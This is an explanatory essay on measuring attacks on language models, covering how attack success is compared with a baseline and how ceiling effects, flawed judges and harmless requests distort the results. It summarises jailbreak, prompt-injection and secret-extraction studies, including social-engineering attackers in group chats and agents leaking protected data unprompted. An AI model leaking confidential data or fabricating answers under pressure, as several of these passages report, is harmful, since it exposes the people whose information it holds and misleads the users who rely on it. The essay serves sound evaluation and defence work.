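# Ceiling effects and baseline leakage in tests of attacks on language models

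## How an attack is compared with a baseline

Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, to refuse some requests and to keep some information confidential. An attack is an input written to get past that training. Some attacks, called jailbreaks, rework a harmful request so that the model complies. Others, called prompt injections, plant an instruction in a document that the model has to read, and others try to get an assistant to reveal a secret. Researchers test an attack by giving a model a set of requests with and without it and comparing how often the training fails. The comparison can mislead if the model often fails without the attack, because the attack can then add few failures. It can also mislead if the model refuses nearly everything, because so few failures are hard to interpret.

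### Why the attack's own rate is not enough

The main result is usually the attack success rate, the share of test requests for which the attack counts as successful. On its own, this rate does not separate the effect of the attack from what the model would have done without it.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, gave eight models 264 harmful requests, first as written and then reworked by a range of jailbreaks. Under attack, the rates of unsafe responses were similar for violent crime (16.67%) and sexual content (17.67%). Without the attacks, the rates were 1.56% and 20.31%. The jailbreaks raised the rate for violent crime by about 15 percentage points, while the rate for sexual content was slightly lower with them than without.

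Tests of prompt injection have the same problem. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, review code changes that an attacker wanted approved. The model approved 13% of them with no attack and 34% with the simplest attack, so the attack accounts for only part of the 34%. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of software that screens documents for injections, also runs the model on clean documents and subtracts how often it does what the attacker wants there, so that spontaneous behaviour is not counted as a successful attack.

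### The parts of the comparison

An experiment of this kind has two arms. The model receives each request in the request set with the attack in the attack arm and without it in the baseline arm.

An attack and its baseline should be tested on the same requests. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) tested ten models that write code and found vulnerable code in 77.4% to 92.3% of outputs under attack, against 1.7% to 5.1% on ordinary coding tasks. But the two conditions also differed in the type of task, so the paper cautions against attributing the ratio of the two rates to the attacker's instruction alone. Maple and colleagues avoid this problem by building every attack prompt from a baseline request and keeping the model's settings the same within each pair.

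A judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, then decides which responses count as successes. Counting every response as a success unless the model declines the request is the obvious rule, but a poor one. A response can open with a refusal and then supply the harmful material, or contain no stock refusal phrase and still be of no help.

The choice of judge changes both the success rates and the gap between attack and baseline. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small models, using 50 harmful requests and three judges. For one attack on Vicuna, an older open model, a search for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 40% against a baseline of 30%. A model that scored how specific and convincing each response was gave 44% against 24%, and a classifier trained on human preferences gave 4% for both the attack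 and the baseline.

When the attacker wants a secret, the success rate is a disclosure rate, the share of runs (single passes through a test scenario) in which the model reveals protected information. This rate depends on what counts as a disclosure. *SwarmLeak* (Farajidizaji, Raina and colleagues, 2026) placed an assistant in a group chat with attackers who posed as colleagues, and counted a disclosure whenever the assistant posted at least one of five protected fields. Looking a field up did not count. Against a single attacker, one model, GLM 5.2, looked up protected data in 64.3% of its runs but posted any of it in only 0.6%. Counting lookups would have made it one of the leakier models in the test instead of one of the safer ones.

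Whatever disclosure or compliance turns up in the baseline arm is baseline leakage, whether it really happened or the judge merely scored it that way. Subtracting the baseline rate from the attack rate gives the lift:

lift = attack rate − baseline rate

Lift is a difference measured in percentage points, though ratios and other scales are possible and can rank the same results differently. Maple and colleagues call the same difference the "Resilience Gap". It is 18.65 − 11.08 = 7.57 points over their whole benchmark, but it was negative for three of their eight models.

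A model's answers also vary from run to run, which complicates the comparison. Models normally choose each piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that starts off the random choices). Depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance for 18% to 28% of the requests. At a temperature of zero, which should remove the randomness, the verdict still changed for 5% to 12% of requests. Larsen attributes the remaining variation to tiny differences in how the hardware does its arithmetic, and in part to the judge.

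Variation of that size can change how models rank. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested the same four models twice on 200 prompts, always choosing the most likely next token. One run gave 14, 25, 11 and 20 unsafe responses, and the other ranked the models differently.

Some studies find less variation between runs. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) also resampled identical requests at temperature zero, and the safety verdicts were stable. Rewording did change them. Of the requests that a model had handled safely, 5% to 13% drew an unsafe response under at least one other phrasing with the same meaning. Newer models may also vary less. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) repeatedly offered models a choice between a sure payment and a gamble worth ten tokens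 on average, and estimated the payment at which each model was indifferent. For three of four current models, that estimate had a standard deviation below 0.04 tokens across repeats; for Claude Opus 5 it was 0.312. However, this test measured choices about gambles rather than refusals, and researchers should measure run-to-run variation separately for each model and task.

### Three versions of one assistant

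In an invented example, a company has a support assistant that can read a confidential field in each customer's record and has instructions never to reveal it. The company writes 200 scenarios in which a conversation involves the record, and runs each of the assistant's three versions once per scenario in each arm. A run counts as a disclosure if the field appears in the assistant's reply.

| Version | Disclosures, baseline arm | Disclosures, attack arm | Lift | Headroom |
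|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky | 180 of 200 (90%) | 190 of 200 (95%) | 5 points | 10 points |
| Middling | 60 of 200 (30%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 30 points | 70 points |
| Refusing | 0 of 200 (0%) | 2 of 200 (1%) | 1 point | 100 points |

The headroom in the last column is one minus the baseline rate, the largest lift that the experiment could have shown.

The attack raised the leaky version's disclosure rate by only 5 points. It may be weak against this version, or the version may disclose so readily without it that even a perfect attack could have added no more than 10 points. The middling version disclosed twice as often under attack, an increase of 30 points, which looks like the clearest result of the three, though another 200 scenarios might give a different figure. This increase is six times the leaky version's, but the attack may not be six times as effective, because the leaky version's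 rate had so little room to rise. The refusing version disclosed twice under attack and never without it. The attack may have found a real weakness, or a second baseline run might also have produced two disclosures.

The leaky row shows a ceiling effect, the loss of information that occurs when rates are so near 100% that differences are hard to see. The refusing row shows a floor effect, the same loss when rates are so near zero. The refusing version has the most headroom possible, so a lack of headroom can't explain its floor effect.

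Both effects can occur in a single experiment. Farajidizaji and colleagues tested on five models whether four coordinated attackers extract more than one attacker working alone. The share of runs with a disclosure ranged from 0% to 99.4% depending on the model. On the two most vulnerable models, nearly every run leaked under either form of attack, so that share could hardly distinguish them. On one of these models, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, the share of protected fields exposed in the first successful attack showed a clearer difference, averaging 85.4% for the single attacker and 68.1% for the team. A fifth model never leaked, so its results don't help show which form of attack is stronger.

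### What the counts estimate

The company is interested in the counts from the 200 invented conversations only as evidence about something else.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use an imaginary clinical trial to distinguish description, inference and evaluation. After three years, 40% of the patients on standard care are alive, compared with 65% of those on a new treatment. The statement that a larger share survived on the new treatment describes the patients in the trial and is indisputable. The claim that the treatment would raise survival among patients in general is an inference. It uses the two observed rates to estimate two unobserved ones, the three-year survival rates of the whole patient population under each treatment. Statisticians call such a target quantity an estimand. Calling the treatment superior is an evaluation, which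 depends on side effects and cost as well as survival.

Chouldechova and colleagues then assign the same two figures to a pair of jailbreaks. Their reasoning also applies to comparing an attack with a baseline, because their formal definition treats the unaltered request as an attack that changes nothing. For them, the estimand depends on a population of requests, a true criterion of success and the conditions under which the attacker works. A test uses a request set to represent the population and a judge to approximate the criterion, and either can be a poor substitute. The two estimands also have to match. Comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another makes no sense, however many patients are studied, and neither does comparing an attack that gets many attempts with a baseline that gets one.

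NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, makes a related distinction for benchmark scores in general. A score can estimate how a model performs on a fixed set of questions, or how it would perform across the wider population of similar questions. The second estimate is less certain because it also depends on which questions were included in the set. NIST also distinguishes variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question.

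That last separation matters for the middling assistant. Its 60 baseline disclosures might come from 60 scenarios that always leak and 140 that never do, in which case a repeat of the baseline arm would give exactly 60 again. Or each scenario might have an independent 30% chance of disclosure, in which case a repeat would give between about 47 and 73 disclosures about 95% of the time. The observed rate is 30% either way, so with one run per scenario, the company cannot tell which of these assistants it has.

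### Three questions put to one experiment

Researchers often use a single experiment of this kind to answer three questions, and each has its own estimand.

The lift is the difference between what the model does with the attack and what it does on the same scenarios without it. It is evidence of whether the attack causes disclosure. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely the two arms match apart from the attack, and the result applies to scenarios like those in the request set.

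For judging how unsafe a model is, the leak rates with and without an attack matter more than the difference between them. The leaky assistant reveals the field in 90% of scenarios with no attacker present, which makes it by far the worst of the three, but its lift is a sixth of the middling version's. A company that chose between those two by lift alone would pick the leaky one. Maple and colleagues treat baseline safety and robustness to attack as related but separate properties because a system with weaker baseline safety can show a smaller drop under attack.

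An estimate of how often disclosure happens in use depends on what real users send, and the attack and baseline arms may contain no information about that. Test designers usually pick requests for other purposes. Maple and colleagues started from roughly 12,000 prompts and kept those that had drawn an unsafe response from at least two of twelve models. They favoured prompts that most of the models had handled safely, and reviewers then chose 24 per category that were clear and easy to rework. This is a reasonable way to find requests where an attack has room to change the response, but it means that the 11.08% baseline is not the rate for the original 12,000 prompts or for requests from real users.

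The leak rate in a test can differ greatly from the rate in use. Suppose that one real conversation in a thousand resembles the company's 200 scenarios, that the others never leak, and that nobody is attacking. The leaky assistant, with a test rate of 90%, would then average 9 disclosures per 10,000 conversations, and the middling one, with a rate of 30%, would average 3. The one-in-a-thousand figure isn't in the table, and the company would have to get it from records of real conversations.

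## Why a high baseline hides what an attack does

In the invented example, the attack raised the leaky assistant's disclosure rate from 90% to 95%, half of the 10 points available. The limit exists because an attack rate cannot go above 100%:

lift = attack rate − baseline rate ≤ 1 − baseline rate = headroom

An attack that extracted the field every time would be equally successful against all three versions of the assistant, but its lift would differ between versions because it would equal each version's headroom. Dividing each lift by its headroom would give 100% for all three, though that adjustment requires its own assumptions.

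When the baseline is 100%, the experiment cannot show an increase. A lift of zero is therefore not evidence that the attack is weak, because even the strongest attack would give the same result.

*Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor* (2019) points out that a measure near its ceiling stops changing with the thing it is meant to measure. Once an assistant reveals something in nearly every run, an attack can hardly raise the rate, even though it could still make the assistant reveal more each time or reveal it sooner.

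### Four possible responses

Lift is also a net figure. If each scenario always gives the same result in a given arm, the assistant discloses in both arms, in neither, only under attack, or only without the attack. The last case can occur because an attack can make a model refuse something it would otherwise have disclosed.

The baseline rate is made up of the scenarios that disclose either way and those that disclose only without the attack. The attack rate is made up of those that disclose either way and those that disclose only under attack. When one rate is subtracted from the other, the scenarios that disclose either way cancel out:

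lift = share only under attack − share only without the attack

Medical statisticians know this problem well, since no patient can both take a treatment and go without it. Ciocănea-Teodorescu, Gabriel and Sjölander (2025), in *Sensitivity analysis for the probability of benefit in randomized controlled trials*, give the limits for a treatment with two possible outcomes. If p₁ is the success rate with the treatment and p₀ the rate without it, the share of people who succeed only with the treatment is at least p₁ − p₀ (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p₁ and 1 − p₀. The share who succeed only without it is the first share minus the average effect, as *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) shows. With an attack in place of the treatment and disclosure in place of recovery, the leaky assistant's two rates allow the following:

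| Response of the scenario | Smallest share | Largest share |
|---|---|---|
| Discloses either way | 85% | 90% |
| Discloses only under attack | 5% | 10% |
| Never discloses | 0% | 5% |
| Discloses only without the attack | 0% | 5% |

The share of scenarios in which the model discloses only under attack must be 5 percentage points higher than the share in which it discloses only without the attack. For example, if the first share is 5%, the second is zero, and if the first is 10%, the second is 5%.

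These limits apply to a reader who has only the two published rates. The company ran the same 200 scenarios in both arms, so it can compare each scenario's two results and count the changes in each direction. Suppose ten scenarios began to disclose under attack and none stopped. If the attack did nothing, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split as uneven as ten to none would occur about once in 500 experiments. If twenty began and ten stopped, the two rates would still be 90% and 95%, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

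An attack can change many results even when the lift is zero. If the model discloses in 90% of scenarios both with and without the attack, it could disclose only under attack in up to 10% of scenarios and only without it in another 10%, so the attack could have changed the result in up to a fifth of them. *What's the Harm?* (2022) makes the same point about interventions in general. A change with no average effect can still leave a sizable group worse off, and even a randomised experiment can only set limits on the size of that group.

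Knowing something about each scenario in advance can tighten the limits. Suppose half of the 200 scenarios are about billing and half are about deliveries. Under attack, the disclosure rate rises from 80% to 90% for billing and falls from 100% to 90% for deliveries. The overall rate is 90% with and without the attack, which is compatible with no change in any scenario. But the rates by topic show that the model must have started disclosing in at least ten billing scenarios and stopped in ten delivery scenarios, so the attack changed at least 10% of the results.

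Real models do not have fixed responses. Watson and Beckers (2026) prove in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* that the same limits apply when outcomes stay random even with all their causes fixed. The four shares then describe pairs of runs, one with the attack and one without, rather than permanent features of a scenario.

Suppose that every scenario has a 90% chance of disclosure without the attack and a 95% chance with it, independently on each run. If each pair contains one run with the attack and one without, disclosure occurs only under attack in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of pairs, and only without it in 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5%. The difference is again 5 points. The attack appears to prevent disclosure in 4.5% of pairs, even though it made disclosure more likely in every scenario.

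Randomness can also narrow the limits. If every scenario has at least a 2% chance of disclosure and at least a 2% chance of non-disclosure, both with and without the attack, then by the formula Watson and Beckers derive, between 6.9% and 9.7% of pairs disclose only under attack. Between 1.9% and 4.7% disclose only without it, so some apparent reversals are unavoidable.

### Successes gained and lost

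Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of change in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, a study of advertising aimed at AI agents. They asked models to rank seven listings, such as beauty products or job adverts. One listing carried an added statement that was true but misleading, and fabricated background material made the statement look important. The attack succeeded if the model ranked that listing in the top two.

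Each ranking had a twin without the intervention, with the same listings in the same order, so the researchers knew where the target had started. The entry rate is the share of targets outside the top two that the intervention brought in. The exit rate is the share of targets already in the top two that dropped out. Together they give the overall rate:

attack rate = baseline rate × (1 − exit rate) + headroom × entry rate

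Subtracting the baseline rate from both sides gives the lift:

lift = headroom × entry rate − baseline rate × exit rate

At a high baseline, the exit rate affects the lift more than the entry rate does. With a baseline of 90%, an entry rate of 45% adds 4.5 points and an exit rate of 5% subtracts 4.5 points, so the lift is zero. With a baseline of 30%, the same rates would give a lift of 30 points.

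When the fabricated material came before the listings in the user's own message, Davidson and colleagues found near-perfect entry rates and negligible exit rates for most models and types of listing. The effect was weaker when the material arrived as a web search result. Some models then frequently pushed out targets that had already been in the top two, so attacking could hurt a seller whose listing already ranked well. GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.4 mini pushed out such targets for supplements and beauty products. Their written reasoning mostly left out the added statement, and when they did mention it, they often treated it as awkward or distracting copy. For rental listings, part of the problem was that five of the eight models misread the statement as a warning sign in 18% to 36% of the responses sampled.

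The attack does not cause every exit, however. The paper treats both rates as zero when an intervention has no effect, which would be right only if a model always produced the same ranking. If the assistant with an independent 90% chance of disclosure in every scenario went through the baseline arm twice, the second run would show an "entry rate" of 90% and an "exit rate" of 10% without any attack. Davidson and colleagues used a low temperature where the models allowed it, which should keep such variation well below that level, but only a repeated baseline could show how much of their exit rate remains once this variation is removed.

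### Statistical power near the ceiling

A high baseline can make an attack's effect harder to detect, depending on how the effect is expressed.

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A standard formula, set out by Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026) in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, gives the number of runs that each arm needs to detect a change from p₀ to p₁:

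runs per arm = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The 7.85 corresponds to 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level. The terms in square brackets measure how much the results vary by chance. They are largest when the rates are near 50% and shrink towards zero as the rates approach 100%. A study therefore needs fewer runs to detect a given difference in percentage points near the ceiling than in the middle of the scale. *Samples in randomized clinical trials with interim analysis* makes the same point about deaths in medical trials.

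By contrast, multiplying the odds of disclosure by a fixed factor changes the rate less when it starts near 100% than when it starts near 50%. The odds are the probability that disclosure happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a rate of 50% means odds of 1 and a rate of 90% means odds of 9. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 50% by almost 17 points, but raises a rate of 97% by only about 1.5 points.

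| Baseline rate | Runs per arm to detect a 5-point rise | Runs per arm to detect a doubling of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1,560 (rise to 55%) | about 133 (rise to 66.7%) |
| 90% | about 430 (rise to 95%) | about 490 (rise to 94.7%) |
| 97% | impossible | about 1,590 (rise to 98.5%) |

The numbers in the last column grow because the evidence near the ceiling comes from the few runs in which the model keeps the secret. With a baseline of 97% and 133 runs per arm, we would expect about four such runs without the attack and two with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

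Which column matters depends on how an attack's effect varies with a model's baseline. If the attack always added 5 points, the leakiest models would need the fewest trials to test it, but no attack can add 5 points to a model with less than 5 points of headroom. If it instead multiplies the odds by a similar factor at every baseline, the leakiest models need the most trials.

The company's own experiment was too small on either count. With 200 runs per arm, it had slightly less than an even chance of detecting a true rise from 90% to 95%, if the analysis treats the two arms as separate samples. Pairing the runs by scenario could raise that chance, depending on how many scenarios change outcome in each direction.

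### One attacker against four

The SwarmLeak experiment, in which attackers posed as colleagues in a group chat, included models at both ends of the scale. Farajidizaji and colleagues wrote two versions of 12 work situations in healthcare, law, finance and software engineering, for a total of 24 scenarios. In one version the colleagues are equals, and in the other one of the attackers leads the team. The assistant's instructions prohibited it from posting any of the five protected fields.

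GLM 5.2 played all the attackers, which followed one of seven conversational strategies, such as creating time pressure or offering an exchange. Either one attacker worked alone or four worked together through a private channel. The lone attacker and the team could each use up to 200,000 tokens per run (tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and the team's planning counted toward its limit. Each combination of scenario and strategy ran once with one attacker and once with four, so each of the five models tested faced 168 runs of each kind.

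| Model under attack | Runs with any field disclosed, one attacker | Same, four attackers | Average share of fields disclosed, one attacker | Same, four attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 99.4% | 98.2% | 85.4% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8% | 95.2% | 91.9% | 74.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 58.9% | 44.6% | 37.7% | 24.6% |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.6% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

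On Nemotron, the single attacker obtained at least one field in 167 of 168 runs and the team of four in 165. The team failed in only three runs, so the single attacker could not have beaten it by more than three. The ceiling also hides any difference between the seven strategies, because each obtained at least one field in 23 or 24 of its 24 runs, both with the single attacker and with the team.

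The average share of fields disclosed could still vary. For the single attacker, it ranged from 72.5% to 95.8% depending on the strategy. In runs with a leak, the single attacker got an average of about 4.3 of Nemotron's five fields, and the team got about 3.5. But unlike the yes-or-no outcome, this share measures how much a single reply gave away, because each run stopped at the first disclosure. A team that got three fields from its first success might have got the other two from the next message.

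On GPT-OSS 120B, the share of runs with a leak had room to rise or fall, and the gap between one attacker and four was the largest, at 14.3 points. If one attacker and four were equally effective against it, a gap that large would occur in only about 1% of such experiments. On Nemotron, the team already got a leak in 98.2% of runs, so a lone attacker could have done at most 1.8 points better. The larger gap on GPT-OSS therefore does not mean that working alone helps more against that model than against Nemotron.

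In 336 runs each, GLM 5.2 leaked one field and Muse Glimmer 30B leaked none, though neither count shows that the true rate is zero. Farajidizaji and colleagues conclude that a single attacker did at least as well as a team on all five models. But these two models leaked so rarely to anyone that the single attacker and the team were almost certain to get similar results. The conclusion therefore rests on the results for GPT-OSS and the shares of fields leaked by Nemotron and Qwen.

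SwarmLeak compares two attacks and has no attack-free arm, so none of the rates in the table shows how much an attack increases leakage above the baseline. An assistant that posts a patient's details to an attacker in 99% of runs might also post them to an honest colleague who asks for help with a referral, and the experiment does not measure how often it would.

### No effect or no room

When the baseline is already near the ceiling and an attack, or an addition to it, makes no difference, either it has no effect or there was no room for an effect to show.

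Psychologists have had this argument over a 2008 experiment in which people who had seen words about cleanliness judged moral transgressions less harshly. A replication found no difference. Šimkovic and colleagues recount that Schnall, the original author, replied that people in the replication had given higher ratings overall, many of them the maximum, so a difference could not appear. Other researchers reanalysed the data without the extreme ratings, or with methods meant to handle them, and still found nothing. One of these researchers simulated the ceiling and estimated that the replication still had 70% to 84% power to detect the original effect.

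Šimkovic and colleagues ran simulations using scores on a scale rather than yes-or-no outcomes. Ceilings distorted both the estimated difference between groups and equivalence tests, which researchers use to show that two groups are practically the same. In some cases the results became more biased and more certain as the ceiling effect grew. An equivalence test is therefore a poor way to decide whether groups differ when scores are near the ceiling.

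In *The Compliance Trap*, Kumar (2026) tested 11 models on tasks that included unanswerable questions, which a model should decline to answer. When Kumar combined a threat, such as being shut down, with an instruction to answer regardless, eight of the models became much less accurate. DeepSeek V4 Pro declined every unanswerable question at baseline but only 15.7% of them in this condition. Accuracy recovered when Kumar removed the instruction and kept the threat, and the instruction alone lowered accuracy in the same eight models.

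A follow-up experiment in 2026 tested whether building up to the question over several turns makes this worse. It asked eight models about places that do not exist, so any substantive answer was a fabrication. With a strong instruction never to refuse, the models did not fabricate in 53.7% of responses. Adding three turns of ordinary factual questions first changed the figure to 54.3%, a tiny difference that, if anything, suggests less fabrication. The study concluded that the extra turns do nothing, possibly because the instruction alone had already taken the effect to its ceiling.

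The rates are not evidence of a ceiling in the ordinary sense, because the models fabricated in 46.3% of responses before the extra turns, leaving 53.7 points of headroom. About half of that headroom comes from two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, that hardly ever fabricated. But the other six did not fabricate in about 36% of their responses, and the extra turns could have changed those.

There could still be a lower ceiling, because the instruction may already have changed every response that this kind of pressure can change. Adding a threat of shutdown to the instruction lowered resistance by only another 2.2 points, which fits that idea. On medical, legal and technical questions, however, the same threat lowered it by 25.7 points, from 70.5% to 44.8%. Asking three genuine medical questions beforehand also lowered it, to 42.2%. These figures are weak evidence, because the samples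 were smaller and the two judges that scored them agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. But they suggest that further pressure can still lower resistance in some subjects.

The experiment tried the extra turns only together with the strong instruction. Testing them without it would have been the best way to separate the two explanations. The models resisted in 87.6% of responses with no such instruction and in 90.7% with mild encouragement to answer, so fabrication could have risen a lot in either condition. If the extra turns had raised it there, that would have suggested a ceiling under the strong instruction. Otherwise, the turns probably have no effect.

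The null result is also less precise than reported. The study had 637 responses per condition, which was supposed to give it a roughly 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect. If the responses are treated as independent, the formula above gives a chance of about 43%, and reaching 80% would take about 1,560 responses per condition. The data are compatible with anything from about 6 points less fabrication to 5 points more. The extra turns are therefore unlikely to have a large effect when the strong instruction is already in place, but their effect without it remains unknown.

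## Where baseline leakage comes from

The right response to a high baseline depends on its cause. The model may really disclose the secret that often in ordinary work, which is a finding about the model. The other causes are problems with the test. The requests may be harmless, the judge may count failures that did not happen, the attacker may be able to guess the secret, or part of the attack may have got into the baseline arm.

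### Disclosure in ordinary work

Agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks, can send information to the wrong people even when nobody is trying to extract it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this with AgentCIScope, a set of 936 simulated office tasks in applications such as email, documents and calendars. In one task, a recruiting coordinator asks the agent to update a hiring manager on the candidates. The files the agent must read also contain a note about an applicant's criminal record, which the manager has no right to see. The agent can finish each task without sharing protected information. A judge model counts a leak if at least one protected item reaches someone who should not have it.

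In the same agent framework (the software that connects a model to its tools), GPT-6 Astra leaked in 45.0% of the tasks and Grok 4.6 in 88.1%. An attack tested on these tasks could therefore add at most 55.0 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 11.9 for Grok 4.6. Both models completed more than 95% of the tasks, so a general inability to do the tasks does not explain the leaks.

No attacker takes part in these tasks. The coordinator is a legitimate user, and nobody asks for the protected item. But Guo and colleagues had a model rewrite the instructions to tempt the agent into sharing too much, for example by asking for a complete, self-contained briefing. They then tested the candidate tasks on an agent that used GPT-5.6 Sol and kept only those on which it leaked. Both steps raise the leak rates, so 45.0% and 88.1% don't estimate how often these agents leak in a real office.

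A tempting instruction belongs in the baseline if the study is about malicious text planted in a document, since a legitimate user could have written the instruction. If the study is about the effect of tempting wording, the right baseline is the coordinator's original request.

The baseline also depends on the framework and the kind of secret being tested. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of the tasks in one framework and 43.6% in another. Across all 12 combinations of model and framework, personal preferences leaked 84.7% of the time on average and credit card details 17.1%. An attack could therefore raise average leakage by at most about 15 percentage points for preferences, compared with about 83 for card details. Researchers can leave more room for an effect by choosing a secret that the model rarely leaks, but their result then covers only that kind of secret.

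Researchers can check for ordinary disclosure by running the tasks without the attack, using the same framework and secrets, and having a person trace where the protected item went. If the item reached the wrong recipient, the baseline is correct, and they should report the disclosure as a separate result.

### Requests that are not harmful

Chouldechova and colleagues observe that most jailbreak studies define a safe model as one that refuses harmful requests. If a request in the test set is actually harmless, a model can safely answer it, but the test still counts the answer as a successful attack.

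Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined 160 "forbidden" questions that had been tested on an earlier generation of models. The reported success rates without a jailbreak were 31% to 52%, and 80% to 94% in some categories. Those rates are a poor guide to current models, but part of the problem was that some of the questions were harmless, and they would still be harmless if put to a newer model.

Harmless requests reduce the lift as well as raising the baseline. Suppose that 40% of a request set is harmless and that the model answers all of those requests in both arms. On the harmful requests, the attack raises compliance from 5% to 50%. The overall rates are then:

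baseline rate = 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 43%

attack rate = 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 70%

The attack added 45 points on the harmful requests, but the lift over the whole set is 27 points. Results on the harmless requests could not change, so including them reduces the lift in proportion to their share of the set.

Tests of secrets have the same problem when the recipient could reasonably know the "secret". Guo and colleagues had a person review 157 items that their tasks treated as protected, and the reviewer agreed with that choice for 94.3% of them. The doubtful cases included telling hotel staff about a guest's preferences, which might help the staff give better service. Personal preferences leaked more often than most other kinds of information in the study, and some of those leaks may not have been failures.

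People can check for this by judging, before they see any responses, whether a model ought to refuse each request. Their standard needs to be sensible as well as precise. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a precise rule that has nothing to do with safety, which counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus".

Dropping every request that the model answered in the baseline arm, instead of using the ratings, can make a useless attack appear to work. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of complying with each request on any run, with or without the attack. The requests that remain after one baseline run all have a recorded baseline of zero, but the model still has a 30% chance of complying with each of them on the next run. The attack would therefore appear to have a lift of about 30 points.

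### A judge that makes mistakes

How much a faulty judge distorts the lift depends on two rates. The true-positive rate, t, is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of unsuccessful responses that it also counts as successes. If the true success rate is p, the judge reports:

observed rate = t × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (t − f) × p

If t and f are the same in both arms, the f at the start cancels when one observed rate is subtracted from the other:

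observed lift = (t − f) × true lift

If a judge has a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.6, an attack that raises the true success rate from 20% to 60% raises the measured rate from 66% to 78%. The baseline looks high and the attack looks weak, even though the attack triples the true success rate.

This judge also reduces the headroom. On average, it counts at most 90% of responses as successes, even if all of them are. With a baseline of 66%, the largest lift it could show is therefore 24 points rather than 34.

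Current judges are much better than this. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six judges with human labels. One of the two test sets contains 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, an older model, and excludes outright refusals. People had labelled 73 of these responses as successful jailbreaks. Mu gives a false-positive rate of 3.9% for the best judge, JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. The other rates in the table follow from Mu's figures for accuracy and F1, a score that combines precision with the true-positive rate. StrongREJECT checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the response is, while the JailbreakBench judge gives a single overall verdict. The last three columns apply the formula to a true rise from 20% to 60%.

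| Judge | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Observed baseline | Observed attack rate | Observed lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 91.8% | 3.9% | 21.5% | 56.6% | about 35 points |
| StrongREJECT | 89.0% | 5.8% | 22.5% | 55.8% | about 33 points |
| JailbreakBench | 75.3% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 49.9% | about 25 points |
| Invented judge from the example | 90% | 60% | 66% | 78% | 12 points |

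None of the three real judges changes the baseline here by more than about 4 points. The JailbreakBench judge still reduces the measured lift by over a third, mainly because it misses a quarter of the real successes.

The formula no longer holds if the judge makes more mistakes in one arm than in the other, and there is reason to expect this. Most unsuccessful responses in a baseline arm may be plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. An attack can produce long, cooperative-looking responses that contain nothing useful, and those are easier to mistake for successes. Suppose in both arms the true success rate is 10% and the judge's true-positive rate is 90%, but the false-positive rate is 1% in the baseline arm and 12% in the attack arm. The observed rates are then 9.9% and 19.8%, so the attack appears to double the success rate when it has no effect.

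Mu's results do not show how large this difference is in practice. JADES had a higher false-positive rate, 5.8%, on the test set that included refusals. But the two sets also differ in their models and attacks, and only one has a label for partial success, which Mu counted as success.

If researchers know the judge's error rates, they can correct the observed lift by dividing it by t − f. For the invented judge, 12 ÷ 0.3 gives the true lift of 40 points, but the division also more than triples the margin of error.

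To find the error rates, people have to label a random sample of responses from each arm without knowing which arm they came from. A sample from one condition isn't enough. Guo and colleagues checked their judge on 50 tasks and found 92.0% agreement with a person, but all 50 came from GPT-6 Astra in one framework. The judge could be more or less accurate on Grok 4.6, whose leak rate was nearly twice as high.

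### Guessable secrets

An attacker who learns nothing from a system may still name the secret correctly. The baseline should include how often this happens, and the rate can be surprisingly high.

In *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of disguising a small firm's prices and costs before the firm sends them to a cloud-based model. The attacker, the company that runs the model, tries to work out the firm's profit margins from the disguised numbers. An estimate within 5 percentage points counts as a success. The firms are invented, so the researchers know the true margins.

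The baseline comes from a "prior-only" attacker that uses the firm's sector and product type but not the numbers. It always guesses the typical margin for that product type, and it was right 28.1% of the time.

One of the four disguises changes the values but keeps their order. An attacker who studied the disguised numbers recovered 29.1% of the margins, which would look like a serious leak without the prior-only rate for comparison. For three of the disguises, seeing the numbers in a single prompt changed the success rate by between −0.6 and +4.4 points. The remaining disguise multiplies every price and cost by the same secret number. This leaves the margins unchanged, so the attacker recovered all of them, a lift of 71.9 points.

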